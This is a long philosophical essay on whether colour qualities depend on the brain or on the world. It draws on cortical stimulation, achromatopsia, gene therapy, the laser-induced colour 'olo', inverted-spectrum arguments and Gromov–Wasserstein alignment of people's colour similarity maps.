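Murphey and Maunsell (2009), in *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, found that patients nearly always detected electrical stimulation of the early visual areas but rarely detected it in the later ones, where they reported only simple shapes and colours. In other studies, stimulating the later areas has made patients experience faces and remembered scenes. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation experiments, suggests that the later areas may normally work through complex patterns of activity that a single electrode cannot easily produce. The failures to detect stimulation therefore count against the idea that any activity in colour-selective cortex produces a colour. They don't show that the brain needs outside input, because the right pattern of activity might be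 enough to produce one.

Cortical implants in blind people can show whether the brain produces colour without input from the eyes. In 1996 Schmidt and colleagues reported on a woman, blind for 22 years, who had 38 fine electrodes in her visual cortex. Weak currents often made her see coloured spots, and stronger ones turned the spots white, greyish or yellowish. Her case shows that a person can see colour without working eyes. She had sight until she was about twenty, however, so it does not show that someone who had never seen colours could experience them. Newer work has concentrated on shape. Fernández and colleagues (2021) implanted 96 electrodes in a woman who had been blind for 16 years, and she learned to recognise some letters.

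Some people who are losing their sight to eye disease have vivid hallucinations, known as Charles Bonnet syndrome. "The Anatomy of Conscious Vision" (ffytche and colleagues, 1998) reports that in brain scans of such people, hallucinations of colour accompanied increased activity in the colour-selective cortex. These hallucinations can be far more detailed than anything an electrode has produced. The scans alone could not show that the activity caused the colours, but Murphey, Yoshor and Beauchamp's result makes that likely.

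### Losing colour while the eyes still work

Damage to the underside of the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, can make the world look grey or washed out even though the cones still work. Doctors call this cerebral achromatopsia. "The Case of the Colorblind Painter" (Sacks and Wasserman, 1987) describes Jonathan I., a painter who lost all colour vision after a car accident at 65. He still knew what colours things were supposed to be, but he could no longer see colours, imagine them or dream in them.

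Leaves reflected light as they had before the painter's accident, so a leaf's reflectance and a working retina are not enough for an experience of green. Nunn could still say that the damage cut the painter off from a green that was on the leaf. The dreams are harder for Nunn to explain, because there was no leaf for the damage to cut the painter off from. Someone who thinks the brain produces the quality would expect the same damage to affect both seeing and dreaming.

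Many people with this condition can still tell apart things that differ only in the wavelengths of light they reflect. They can find the border between two patches of equal brightness, for example, although both look grey. The brain can therefore use information about wavelength without producing an experience of hue, so good performance on a colour test does not prove that a person or animal sees colours.

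Brain damage can also spare the experience of colour when nearly all other sight is lost. Zeki, Aglioti and colleagues (1999), in *The neurological basis of conscious color perception in a blind patient*, studied a man, PB, who became virtually blind after an electric shock reduced the blood supply to his brain, but who still consciously saw colours. His colour constancy was severely impaired, so the colour he named for a surface changed with the light reflected from it. When he recognised colours, activity increased mainly in the two earliest visual areas of the cortex. His case makes it doubtful that every experience of colour requires a fully working colour centre beyond those areas. However, PB was looking at real patches, so his case does not show whether a coloured object is necessary.

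### New signals from the eye

Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone and confuse certain hues with grey. In "Gene Therapy for Red–Green Colour Blindness in Adult Primates" (2009), Mancuso and colleagues used a virus to carry the human gene for the L-cone pigment into the retinas of two adult males. The monkeys had learned to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones for a reward. Before treatment, they failed when the patch was blue-green or red-violet. About five months after treatment, they began to succeed with these hues, and the improvement lasted.

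The experiment shows that an adult brain can use signals from a type of cone the animal never had before. This counts against the view that the brain can use only signals it has received since infancy. It does not settle what quality an animal will experience when new signals arrive, because a monkey can pass the test if the patch looks different from grey in any way. The monkeys may have seen red and green for the first time, or the new signals may have entered the circuits that already served blue and yellow, so that a patch which used to look grey now looked faintly bluish.

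People given a similar treatment can describe what they see. In inherited achromatopsia, unlike the cerebral kind, the cones fail, so patients see only with their rods and have never seen colours. *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues, 2023) describes four such patients, each given a working copy of the faulty gene in one eye. Standard clinical tests found no colour vision, but the patients consistently said that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different from before, so the researchers designed further tests to find out why.

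Colours looked about equally light to the patients through either eye, as they would if the rods alone determined lightness. Yet the patients could detect a coloured stimulus only with the treated eye. Even then, they were slow to pick it out among other items, and slower when there were more items, whereas most people notice a red spot among grey ones at once. McKyton and colleagues concluded that the patients' colour perception was very limited and different from ordinary colour vision. This is good evidence because the untreated eye, connected to the same brain, served as a control.

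The patients found it hard to say what had changed. CFHU, a Canadian charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, quotes the researchers' report that red "glows differently, shines, or appears on a different plane than the background". One patient told McKyton it was like a different dimension, according to Drug Discovery News' *Restoring color vision with gene therapy*. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the patients saw a hue. Someone seeing red for the first time would have no reason to call it "red", and someone seeing a new kind of lustre might describe it as the patients did.

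Rods respond very weakly to long wavelengths, which may explain why red was the exception. ScienceAlert's *People with complete color blindness given their first sight of color* suggests that active rods may have interfered with the signals from the new cones, except where a red object barely activated the rods.

After gene therapy for achromatopsia, some patients' brains receive new signals from the cones. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* reports that two of four treated children had cone signals in the visual cortex, arranged in an orderly map that untreated patients lacked. *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* reviews a trial of a related treatment in which colour vision responded in 6 of 23 participants.

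Red objects had surrounded these patients all their lives, so the objects alone were not enough to make them experience red. Working cones did not quickly give them an ordinary experience of red either, perhaps because their cortex had developed without signals from cones. But the patients were looking at red objects when they noticed the change, so the treatment does not test whether a brain can produce red without a red object.

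### A green that no surface can have

No surface or lamp viewed in the ordinary way can stimulate the M cones alone, because every wavelength they respond to also stimulates the L cones, the S cones or both. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) tried to do it by aiming a laser at one cone after another. They called the resulting colour "olo".

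The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each participant's retina and identified the type of each. They then tracked the eye's movements with infrared light while delivering 100,000 tiny doses of visible laser light a second to the chosen cones. The participant saw a square less than a degree wide, slightly to one side of where they were looking.

The researchers estimated that each target cone captured a third of the laser light aimed at it and that its neighbours captured the rest. One participant's cones were 60% L, 32% M and 8% S. If the laser sends one unit of light to each of that person's M cones, and the two-thirds that escapes spreads evenly over all the cones, each cone receives 0.32 × 2/3 ≈ 0.21 units of stray light. An M cone then receives 0.33 + 0.21 = 0.54 units in total, about 2.6 times as much as an L cone, which receives only the stray light. This is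 far from pure M activity, but it was enough to take the colour outside the natural range.

Five people made 222 colour matches. They called olo "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", and they had to add white to it before it matched the nearest single-wavelength light. Those lights, between 501 and 512 nanometres, are the most saturated that people ordinarily see in that region, so olo was even more saturated. When the researchers deliberately aimed each dose of light two cones away from its target, the participants saw the laser's ordinary colour. The participants could tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background, but they could only guess when the doses missed. Three of the five were co-authors, but they did not know which condition they were in, and the line task did not depend on how they described the colours.

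A single green laser produced colours from orange to blue-green, depending on which cones it hit. Holt's theory that a colour is the frequency of the light cannot explain this. Byrne and Hilbert's simple formulas also give the wrong result for olo. They assign some yellow to anything that stimulates the L and M cones together more than the S cones, so olo should look yellowish green, but the participants saw a bluish green.

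Olo shows that people can experience a colour they have never seen on any surface. The laser produced it by acting on the cones, so olo is not evidence that the brain can produce colour without the eye. Fong and colleagues point out that the experiment on squirrel monkeys could not reveal what the animals experienced. They suggest using their method to send a colour-blind person's brain the signals that a third type of cone would produce, and asking the person what they see.

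### The argument from hallucination

The evidence from the cortex supports an old argument in a new form:

1. When someone sees a green leaf, their brain is in a certain state.
2. Current could in principle put the brain in the same state with nothing green in view.
3. The experience would then have the same quality as seeing the leaf.
4. The quality therefore does not depend on the leaf, and the brain state alone settles it.

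Nobody has carried out the second step in full. Researchers have produced patches of colour, not the sight of a leaf, but there is no obvious reason why a better device could not do more. The larger gap is in the last step. The experiments give good support to the claim that no green thing has to be present. Internalism makes the much stronger claim that the brain state *alone* settles the quality, whatever the person's surroundings and past. These studies don't establish that, because every patient in them had a body, a past and ancestors who lived among coloured things.

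In "Qualia Ain't in the Head" (2006), Alex Byrne and Michael Tye rejected internalism, which they stated as the claim that if two people are exactly alike inside, their experiences have the same quality, however different their worlds. Stimulating a brain with an electrode cannot test this claim, because a test would require two such people.

### Representing a colour that is not there

Fred Dretske argued in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) that the quality of an experience is the property that the experience represents things as having. A representation can be wrong, as when a faulty fuel gauge reads "full" although the tank is empty, and the petrol it represents need not be inside the gauge either. What a gauge represents depends on its function, so an identical gauge fitted to a water tank would represent water. Dretske held that brain states likewise represent colours because of the functions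 that evolution and learning have given them. On this view, the surgeon's current causes the patient's experience to represent blue-purple although nothing blue-purple is there.

On this reply, the experimental results are sound and only the inference to internalism is mistaken. Nor does it follow that a colour absent from the room must be in the brain. In *Sensory Qualities, Sensible Qualities, Sensational Qualities*, Byrne challenges Hume and Hayek on this point, asking why, if nothing in the outer world is coloured, we should suppose that sensations are coloured rather than that nothing is. He treats after-images similarly. A person can truthfully say that an after-image looks the same shade of blue as a tie, so "blue" means the same in both cases. But like Place, he allows that no blue thing need be present.

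Colour experience without a coloured object is hard to explain because the colour is vividly apparent even though nothing nearby has it. Representing green is not enough, since a person can think about green with their eyes shut without seeing any. Dretske answered that sensory systems represent differently from thought, with functions fixed mainly by evolution rather than by what the person has learned. This distinguishes sensory representation from thought but hardly explains why sensory representation is vivid. Internalists have the same problem, since nobody can explain why activity in one patch of cortex should produce an experience of blue-purple.

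### Seeing and hallucinating as different kinds of state

Naive realists, such as Allen, cannot use Dretske's reply, because they hold that the leaf's own green makes the experience what it is. They usually adopt disjunctivism, the view that seeing and hallucinating are different kinds of state, even when the person cannot tell them apart. J. L. Austin illustrated the principle in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962) with a bar of soap that looks just like a lemon but is a different kind of thing. Disjunctivists reject the third step of the argument, because the hallucination might seem the same without having the same quality.

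If a certain brain state is enough to produce a hallucination of green, and the same state occurs when someone sees a leaf, it should have the same effect then. The leaf's green would have nothing left to explain, which is an obvious objection to locating the quality of colour in the object. M. G. F. Martin replied in "The Limits of Self-Awareness" (2004) that there may be nothing more to say about such a hallucination than that the person cannot tell it, by reflection, from seeing a green thing. If so, the hallucination can be described only by reference to seeing a green thing, and it cannot make the leaf's green redundant in explaining real seeing.

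Martin's reply is consistent, but it leaves the hallucination with very little character of its own. The patient who saw blue-purple could have compared it with other colours, and Murphey, Yoshor and Beauchamp could predict the hue from the responses they recorded. It is more natural to say that the current produced an experience with a definite quality. The experiments are therefore harder for naive realists to explain than for Dretske, though they do not refute either.

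### Whether the brain needs a past

Externalists may also say that a brain state has the quality of green only because of earlier contact with green things. Schmidt's patient had seen colours before she went blind, and so had the people with Charles Bonnet syndrome. People blind from birth, by contrast, do not generally report colours in their dreams.

Some colour experiences are harder to trace to earlier contact with coloured objects. Ramachandran and Hubbard (2001) described a man with faulty S cones who also had synaesthesia, in which one kind of stimulus triggers another kind of experience. Numerals looked coloured to him, and he said that some of these "Martian colours" were ones he had never seen in the world. This was one man's report, and his cones may occasionally have let him glimpse such colours. Olo is better documented. An externalist can say that the participants already knew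 less saturated blue-greens and that their brains produced a more saturated version, but their earlier contact was then with other colours, not with olo.

The externalist can appeal to the history of the species instead. The man's ancestors had working S cones, and many female squirrel monkeys have three types of cone, so even the treated males had ancestors that could tell red from green. This appeal covers more cases but makes the theory harder to test on any creature that evolved.

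Even if every brain that produces colours has a suitable past, the past may matter only as a cause. A cortex that has never received signals from cones may fail to grow the right connections, but an internalist can accept this and say that only the connections, once grown, count. A lamp can burn skin just as the sun does, and the burn hurts just as much, but it is not sunburn because the sun didn't cause it. The dispute is over whether the quality of green depends on its causal history, like being sunburn, or only on the present state of the body, like the pain.

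In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment (1987), lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a living man, with no past and no ancestors. Internalists say that the copy would see green as the man does. Dretske accepted that on his theory it would have no experiences at all, but he thought that people's intuitions about so strange a case deserved little weight. His caution is fair, but his theory still has a consequence that few people believe and no experiment can confirm.

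### Pautz's challenge

Adam Pautz used findings about the brain to argue against externalism. In "Sensory Awareness Is Not a Wide Physical Relation" (2006), he argued that similarities among experiences match similarities among neural responses better than they match similarities among external properties. For the claim about external properties, he could draw on the mismatch Hardin had noted between hues and reflectances.

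Some neural responses match the colours people see much better than others do. Brouwer and Heeger (2009) scanned people looking at different colours and found that colours that look alike produced similar patterns of activity in two of the later visual areas. This was less clear in the earlier areas. Other researchers have shown each eye a different colour and rapidly swapped the two. The colour people saw changed from time to time, even though the pattern of swapping stayed the same. Activity in the later areas changed with the colour people saw, while activity in the earlier areas followed the light reaching their eyes.

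Pautz imagined two people whose visual systems respond to the same reflectances in the same circumstances but process the signals differently. If the quality of an experience were simply the outer property that the brain state tracks, their experiences would have to be the same. Because quality seems to depend so closely on processing, Pautz thought it much more plausible that their experiences would differ, with one person seeing a fruit as a pure hue and the other seeing it as a mixture of two.

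The correlations alone don't show that the quality of colour is independent of anything outside the brain. The later visual areas help cause the judgement that two colours look alike, and they are closer to it in the causal chain than the coloured object is. Their activity would therefore probably fit people's judgements better than the object's properties do, whether or not the quality depends on something outside. Similarly, readers' expectations of tomorrow's weather match their newspaper's forecast better than they match the weather itself, even though the expectations are about the weather.

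Externalists can answer more directly that the two people represent different properties of the same fruit. Every surface has many properties, including Byrne and Hilbert's hue-magnitudes, and differences in processing could determine which of them an experience represents. Similarities among the properties would then match similarities among the experiences. This answer accounts for the imagined pair, but it requires giving up the simple theory that an experience represents whatever reflectance the brain state tracks. On this view, the external properties match the experiences so well because the brain's processing selects them.

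Cutter denies that colours are physical properties, so he does not need reflectances to resemble each other in the way colours do. But he still has to explain why the brain's responses would match the similarities among qualities that have no evident effect on the brain.

Like Dretske, Pautz held that experiences represent colours, but he thought the brain's inner workings play the main part in determining which colours they represent. He did not conclude that neurons have those colours, and thought that perhaps nothing does. His argument is strong against theories in which the brain only tracks reflectance. It is weaker against externalists who accept that processing matters and claim only that something outside the head matters too, because none of the evidence comes from brains that work in the same way but have different surroundings or histories.

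## Does structure fix quality?

Hayek held that a colour's quality consists entirely of its relations to other colours. If so, two people whose colours stand in all the same relations must experience those colours in the same way. John Locke had described an apparent counterexample, which philosophers call an inverted spectrum, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). A violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would sort flowers in the same way and use the same words for them, so neither would notice the difference.

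In a common modern version, tomatoes look to Ann the way grass looks to Ben, and grass looks to her the way tomatoes look to him. Both call tomatoes "red" because that is the word each learned for the colour of tomatoes. But the exchange must also include colours other than red and green. Orange things must look to Ann the way lime things look to Ben, or she would not agree with him that orange looks reddish.

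### Relabelling the ring of hues

An inversion stays hidden only if it preserves every relation between colours. On the ring of red, yellow, green and blue, red things could look to Ann like any of Ben's four hues. Yellow things must then look like one of that hue's two neighbours, which leaves only one possible hue each for green and blue things. So 4 × 2 = 8 of the 24 ways to reassign the four hues keep every neighbour relation. One changes nothing, and the other seven are inversions. Exchanging only red and yellow is not one of the seven, because purple things would then have to look both blue and yellow to Ann, and no colour does.

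Real colours are less symmetrical than this ring. At full saturation, yellow is much lighter than the other three hues, and blue is the darkest. Partly for this reason, Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, describe human colour space as an asymmetric cone. The hues are also unevenly spaced. The Munsell system, a colour atlas whose steps are meant to look equal, divides the hue circle into 100 steps. Red to yellow, yellow to green and green to blue take 20 steps each, but blue back to red through purple takes 40.

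The table names Ann's experiences by the hues that Ben would recognise, and applies both asymmetries to the eight relabellings:

| Red things look | Yellow things look | Green things look | Blue things look | Lightest hue still yellow? | Widest gap still between blue and red? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | yellow | green | blue | yes | yes |
| green | yellow | red | blue | yes | no |
| blue | green | yellow | red | no | yes |
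| red | blue | green | yellow | no | no |
| yellow | red | blue | green | no | no |
| yellow | green | blue | red | no | no |
| green | blue | red | yellow | no | no |
| blue | red | yellow | green | no | no |

Because yellow is lighter than the other pure hues, the only exchange that might preserve the structure is swapping red and green. But the gap between blue and red is wider than the gap between blue and green, which rules out that swap too. Munsell's blue is slightly greener than the blue most people call pure. Correcting for this would narrow the difference between the gaps, but probably not remove it.

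The difference in lightness between yellow and blue rules out an exchange of the two unless black and white are exchanged too, as the psychologist Stephen Palmer pointed out in "Color, Consciousness, and the Isomorphism Constraint" (1999). Other asymmetries count against this combined exchange. Dark yellow looks brown or olive, as if it were a different colour, whereas its counterpart under the exchange, pale blue, still looks blue.

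The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in "Pseudonormal Vision" (1996) that a few real people may experience red things as others experience green things, and the reverse. One genetic fault puts the M pigment into the L cones, and another puts the L pigment into the M cones. Either fault alone makes a man colour-blind, but a man with both would have three working types of cone and would pass the usual tests. If his brain processed the signals from each type of cone as other brains do, his red–green signals would be reversed. But nobody has identified such a man, and physiologists have found little apart from the pigment that distinguishes an L cone from an M cone, so exchanging the pigments may simply turn each type into the other.

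If such a man did see red things as green, recordings from his brain might reveal it. *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color* reports that cells in the primary visual cortex of primates respond more than twice as strongly to red as to green, and more strongly to blue than to yellow. His cortex might instead respond more strongly to green things. That would be evidence that his red and green signals were swapped, but the asymmetry alone does not explain why each signal goes with the quality it does.

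### A map with only one match

If human colours have no symmetries, any exchange among them alters some relation between them. Inversion would then be detectable, because an inverted person who reported honestly and in enough detail would eventually disagree with everyone else. But this would not prove that two people whose reports agree have the same experiences.

Three pins stuck in a ruler at 0, 1 and 3 centimetres form a pattern without symmetries. Three street lamps at 0, 1 and 3 kilometres form the same pattern, and only one pairing of pins with lamps keeps the distances in proportion, even though pins and lamps are different things. Ann's experiences might likewise match Ben's in only one way even though none of hers has the same quality as any of his. An inversion rearranges one set of qualities, but here a second set has the same arrangement as the first, and the lack of symmetry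 doesn't rule this out.

More relations, for instance between colours and sounds, feelings or memories, would help if several matchings were still possible. Once only one is left, they can only confirm it.

The asymmetries matter more if Ann and Ben have the same set of qualities. Red is more like orange than like green, and it is hard to see how that could be otherwise while red and orange stay as they are. Two people with the same qualities could then arrange them in only one way that fits their reports. People have similar eyes and brains, which is a good reason to expect them to have the same set, but that reason comes from biology, not from the structure of colours.

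### From ratings to a quality space

Researchers can investigate whether human colours have symmetries. They usually begin by asking people how alike pairs of colours look, then use the answers to build a quality space, a map in which similar colours lie close together.

Suppose someone rates blue and purple as 2 apart, purple and orange as 5 apart, and blue and orange as 7 apart. The three colours fit on a line, at 0, 2 and 7. Four hues rated 5 apart between neighbours and 7 apart between opposites do not fit on a line, but they fit the corners of a square almost exactly, since a square with sides of 5 has diagonals of about 7.1. With more colours, a computer searches for the positions that best reproduce the ratings, and it places hues in a ring without that shape being specified in advance.

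Careless assumptions can distort such a map. Paßler and Doerig describe how the psychologist Hans Henning built a space of smells in 1916. He began with six primary smells, which he and two collaborators had chosen while walking through a botanical garden, and ended with a prism that had one at each corner. Later researchers questioned whether there were six. Even a careful map is based on what people report, and Paßler and Doerig treat it as a stand-in for the structure of experience, not a direct measurement of it. Someone who rates orange as close to red may be relying partly on the words or on what they know about paint.

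For *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues collected online ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with atypical colour vision, most of whom probably had some form of red–green colour-blindness. In each trial, participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated the difference between them. The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. No participant rated more than 162 of these pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people to make each map.

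### Matching two maps without labels

The older way to compare two such maps is to match each colour in one map to the same colour in the other and calculate how well the distances agree. This assumes that red things give both groups corresponding experiences, which the inverted spectrum calls into question. Kawakita and colleagues avoided the assumption by using Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, which matches the maps using only the distances within each one.

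The method is easiest to picture as moving sand. Each of the n colours in the first map starts with 1/n of the sand, and each colour in the second map must end up with 1/n. A plan, written Γ, states how much sand goes from each colour in the first map to each colour in the second. The computer looks for the plan with the lowest cost:

minimise over Γ: Σ [D(i, j) – D′(k, l)]² × Γ(i, k) × Γ(j, l)

- D(i, j) is the distance between colours i and j in the first map.
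- D′(k, l) is the distance between colours k and l in the second map.
- Γ(i, k) is the amount of sand that goes from i to k, and Γ(j, l) the amount that goes from j to l.
- Σ means that one adds up the result for every choice of i, j, k and l.

A plan has a high mismatch score if it sends two colours that are close together to two that are far apart, or the reverse. Suppose Ann and Ben give identical ratings for blue, purple and orange, with distances of 2, 5 and 7. Pairing each colour with itself gives a score of 0. Pairing Ann's blue with Ben's orange, her orange with his blue, and purple with purple compares a distance of 2 with 5, and 5 with 2. Each squared difference is 9, each pair counts in both orders, and each Γ is 1/3, so the score is (9 + 9) × 2 ÷ 9 = 4. The computer would choose the first plan without using the colours' names.

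On the symmetrical ring of four hues, all eight relabellings fit perfectly, so the method could not choose between them. For 93 colours there are more than 10^144 possible one-to-one pairings, far too many to try. Kawakita and colleagues ran 200 searches from random starting plans for each comparison and kept the plan with the smallest mismatch. They also added a term that favours spreading each colour's match over several colours, which makes good plans easier to find. They looked at the labels only after this matching was done, to count how many colours the plan had paired with themselves.

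### Typical and atypical colour vision

Kawakita and colleagues repeated each comparison with 20 different pairs of groups. The figures are averages:

| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Same colour is among the best three | Same colour is among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
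| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

In the typical groups, a colour's best match was a different colour about half the time, but the right colour was nearly always among the five best matches, as one would expect when many of the 93 colours look alike. If the map had a symmetry, at least two very different plans would have fitted equally well, and the computer would probably have chosen a wrong one in some of the 20 comparisons. None of the comparisons between typical groups came close to chance. People's map of their colours therefore seems to have no symmetry large enough for an inversion to go undetected.

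Comparing typical and atypical groups shows why the method is useful. In one example, the best plan matched almost no colour in one map with the same colour in the other, even though the distances in the two maps were fairly strongly correlated (0.66). Reddish and greenish colours lie close together in the atypical map but far apart in the typical one. Simulations by the same researchers showed that maps with a correlation of about 0.7 can align almost perfectly or hardly at all.

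Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose maps do not align have different experiences. That is plausible for reds and greens but less clear for blue. The plan has to fit all the distances at once, so a disagreement about reds and greens can change how other colours are matched. A colour-blind man's blue might be just like other people's even though the plan pairs it with a different colour.

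Individual differences are a further difficulty because pooling participants' data hides them. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers built a separate three-dimensional space for each participant from judgements of 58 colours, and found that each space helped predict that participant's other judgements. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning two people's maps would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

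They do not claim to have shown that people with typical vision share the same red. They consider a successful alignment necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and they add that language models also produce colour ratings that align with people's.

In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen says he thinks some reports of the research claimed too much. He objects that if a colour's relations to other colours determine what it is like, a difference in one colour changes the relations of all the others. Someone who sees red differently from other people would therefore see every other colour differently. Since people disagree about which green is pure, perhaps no two of them would share any colour experience.

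A defender can answer that experiences may be more or less alike. If one of the 93 colours moves, it changes 92 of the 4,278 distances between different colours, or about 2%, and each of the other colours keeps 91 of its 92 relations. This answers the objection that a small difference in structure would leave no experiences alike. But it replaces "the same green" with "nearly the same green", and the defender must then explain how much a given difference in structure changes the quality.

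### Children and adults

Adults may give similar colour ratings because they have used the same colour words for years. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study of children. Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues designed a touch-screen task in which children rated how alike two colours looked on a four-level scale that used pictures instead of words. The researchers compared Japanese children aged 3 to 12 and Chinese children aged 6 to 8 with Japanese adults.

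According to BBC Science Focus' *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say*, the children's arrangement of colours was almost the same as the adults', with slight differences by age and little difference between the two countries. The usual arrangement therefore does not seem to require long experience with colour words. But the study used only nine colours (36 pairs), and only about half of the three-year-olds finished the task. It also does not rule out an inverted spectrum, since a child with inverted experiences would give the same answers as other children.

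### Reading a colour from other people's brains

Evidence from the brain does not rely on what people say. *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels tested whether some people's brain activity could reveal which colour another person was looking at. Fifteen adults first watched a black-and-white chequered pattern move across their field of view while a scanner recorded which parts of the visual cortex responded to each position. The researchers used these recordings to work out how patterns of activity in one brain correspond to patterns in another.

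The participants then watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, at two levels of brightness. Bannert and Bartels trained a computer program to recognise the colours from the brain activity of all but one participant, and tested it on the one left out. It identified the colour more often than chance, although the researchers had not used any colours to align the brains with one another. In University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025), Bartels says he was surprised that even subtle differences between colours produce such similar patterns in different people.

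The program succeeded partly because brain cells' colour preferences vary across the visual field in the same way in different people. Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* reports that in one brain area, cells that serve the centre of view tended to respond more to yellow, and cells that serve the edges tended to respond more to red. The program can use these preferences to tell which colour is present, but they may not be what makes red look different from yellow. The experiment did not include blue, so it did not test the whole ring of hues.

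If the brain's inner state determines the quality of an experience, two people whose brains are alike in every relevant way cannot have opposite experiences of red. On this view, similar responses in different brains are good evidence against widespread inversion. Bannert thinks the relation between brain activity and experience might still differ between people, and the scans cannot rule this out. But it would be odd for similar brains to produce very different experiences, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they do.

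### Structuralists about experience

Some philosophers and neuroscientists now hold a view close to Hayek's, which Paßler and Doerig call neurophenomenal structuralism. They think each experience is defined by its similarities to and differences from other experiences, and that brain activity has the same pattern. On this view, if one person's colour spectrum were inverted relative to another's but every relation between the colours were preserved, their experiences would be the same.

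The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who worked on both the alignment study and the study of children, and the mathematician Hayato Saigo supported the view with the Yoneda lemma. This theorem belongs to category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) summarises its use here as the idea that all of an object's relations to other objects fully characterise it. The lemma implies that two objects with the same pattern of arrows are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. But the dispute is over whether having the same structure is enough for being the same experience. Mathematicians can ignore any further difference between isomorphic objects because they have no use for one, but that doesn't rule out a further difference between two experiences of green.

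Newman's objection to Russell also threatens structuralism, since any collection of the right size has a given structure under some relation. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, raise a similar problem. Suppose a mathematical structure belongs to experience whenever its items are qualities and its axioms hold. A topology is a choice of which groups of items count as "open", subject to a few rules. For the hues red, yellow, green and blue, one could count every group as open, or only the red-yellow pair, the green-blue pair, all four hues together and the empty group. Both choices obey the rules whatever the hues are like, but they are incompatible, so experience would have two contradictory structures.

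Kleiner and Ludwig's solution is to say that a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes whenever a move from one experience to another fails to preserve the structure, and only then. Relative similarity between colours is such an aspect, because people notice when one colour stops looking more like a second than like a third. An arbitrary choice of open groups is not, because it can change without anything looking different.

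This seems a good answer, but it requires the structuralist to rely on one particular relation, looking alike, which people know by having experiences. Other relations with the same pattern are not enough. Someone who wants to explain all quality as structure must then either explain looking alike in other terms or accept that at least one part of experience is more than structure.

The same objection applies to the brain, where some relation among the cells will always match the map of colours. Paßler and Doerig use the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Nothing the ant does depends on the likeness. They argue that a pattern of activity can account for the structure of experience only if later processes in the brain use the pattern, so that it shapes what people report. This excludes most accidental matches. It also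 means that Bannert and Bartels's program may have read information that the brain does not use to tell colours apart.

### Qualities behind the relations

Defenders of intrinsic quality hold that relations between experiences depend on what the experiences are like in themselves. They say orange resembles red because of how each looks, and a world with only the resemblance and nothing that looked any way would contain no colours. Someone whose whole view is filled by an evenly lit green screen sees no other colour to compare it with, yet the screen still looks green. A structuralist can reply that the green keeps its relations to colours the person could see, just as a chess bishop keeps its powers when it stands alone on the board. The rules of chess are all there is to being a bishop, but the two sides disagree about whether relations to other colours are all there is to being green.

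Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, defines qualia as the aspects of experience that nobody has a reasonable way to identify across people. On this definition, Ann and Ben can establish that they agree about the relations between their colours, but not that they have the same green. Kleiner leaves open whether this limit comes from the nature of experience or only from the way brains are built.

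The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued in "The Inverted Spectrum" (1982) that the difference is real even if two people cannot detect it. He considered an inversion within one person. If Ann woke one morning to red grass and green tomatoes, she would notice at once. She might later learn to call grass "green" again and react to it as she used to, but her experience of grass would still differ from before. If colour experience can change this way within one person, it makes sense to suppose that it differs in the same way between two. A structuralist can answer that Ann notices only because today's colours no longer match the ones she remembers, so her case involves a change in relations.

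Hendren and colleagues defend a position between the two sides. They work on integrated information theory, which identifies each experience with a structure of causes and effects within the physical system that has the experience. They agree with the structuralists that all quality is structure, but they locate the structure of green within the experience of green rather than in its relations to blue or red. Similarly, a circle can be described by its own parts without comparing it to squares. If they are right, Ann and Ben could have the same map of colours but different experiences, because the inner structure at each point might differ.

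Green does not seem to have parts, which is a difficulty for the theory. Hendren and colleagues admit that introspection rarely breaks a colour down, but they hope that maps of similarity will provide clues to the inner structure of colours. The theory's accounts of particular experiences have so far concentrated on space, time and objects. Until someone describes the structure of green, the claim that it has one is a prediction of the theory, not a finding. Holt similarly speculated that colours are compounds too fast for anyone to analyse.

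### Illusionism

Illusionists hold that an explanation of the structure of colours and how people react to them leaves nothing out. In "Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness" (2016), Keith Frankish held that introspection misrepresents what happens in the brain, so that people believe they are acquainted with a private, indescribable quality when they are not. He did not deny that people see green or that green looks different from red. On this view, the inverted spectrum rests on a mistake, because it swaps qualities that nobody has.

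Daniel Dennett had already imagined, in "Quining Qualia" (1988), two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy a coffee they once loved. Chase says the coffee tastes the same but his preferences have changed. Sanborn says his preferences are the same but the coffee now tastes different to him. Dennett argued that neither man can be sure by introspection that his description of himself is correct. If each man knew a quality perfectly just by having it, he should easily be able to tell whether it had changed.

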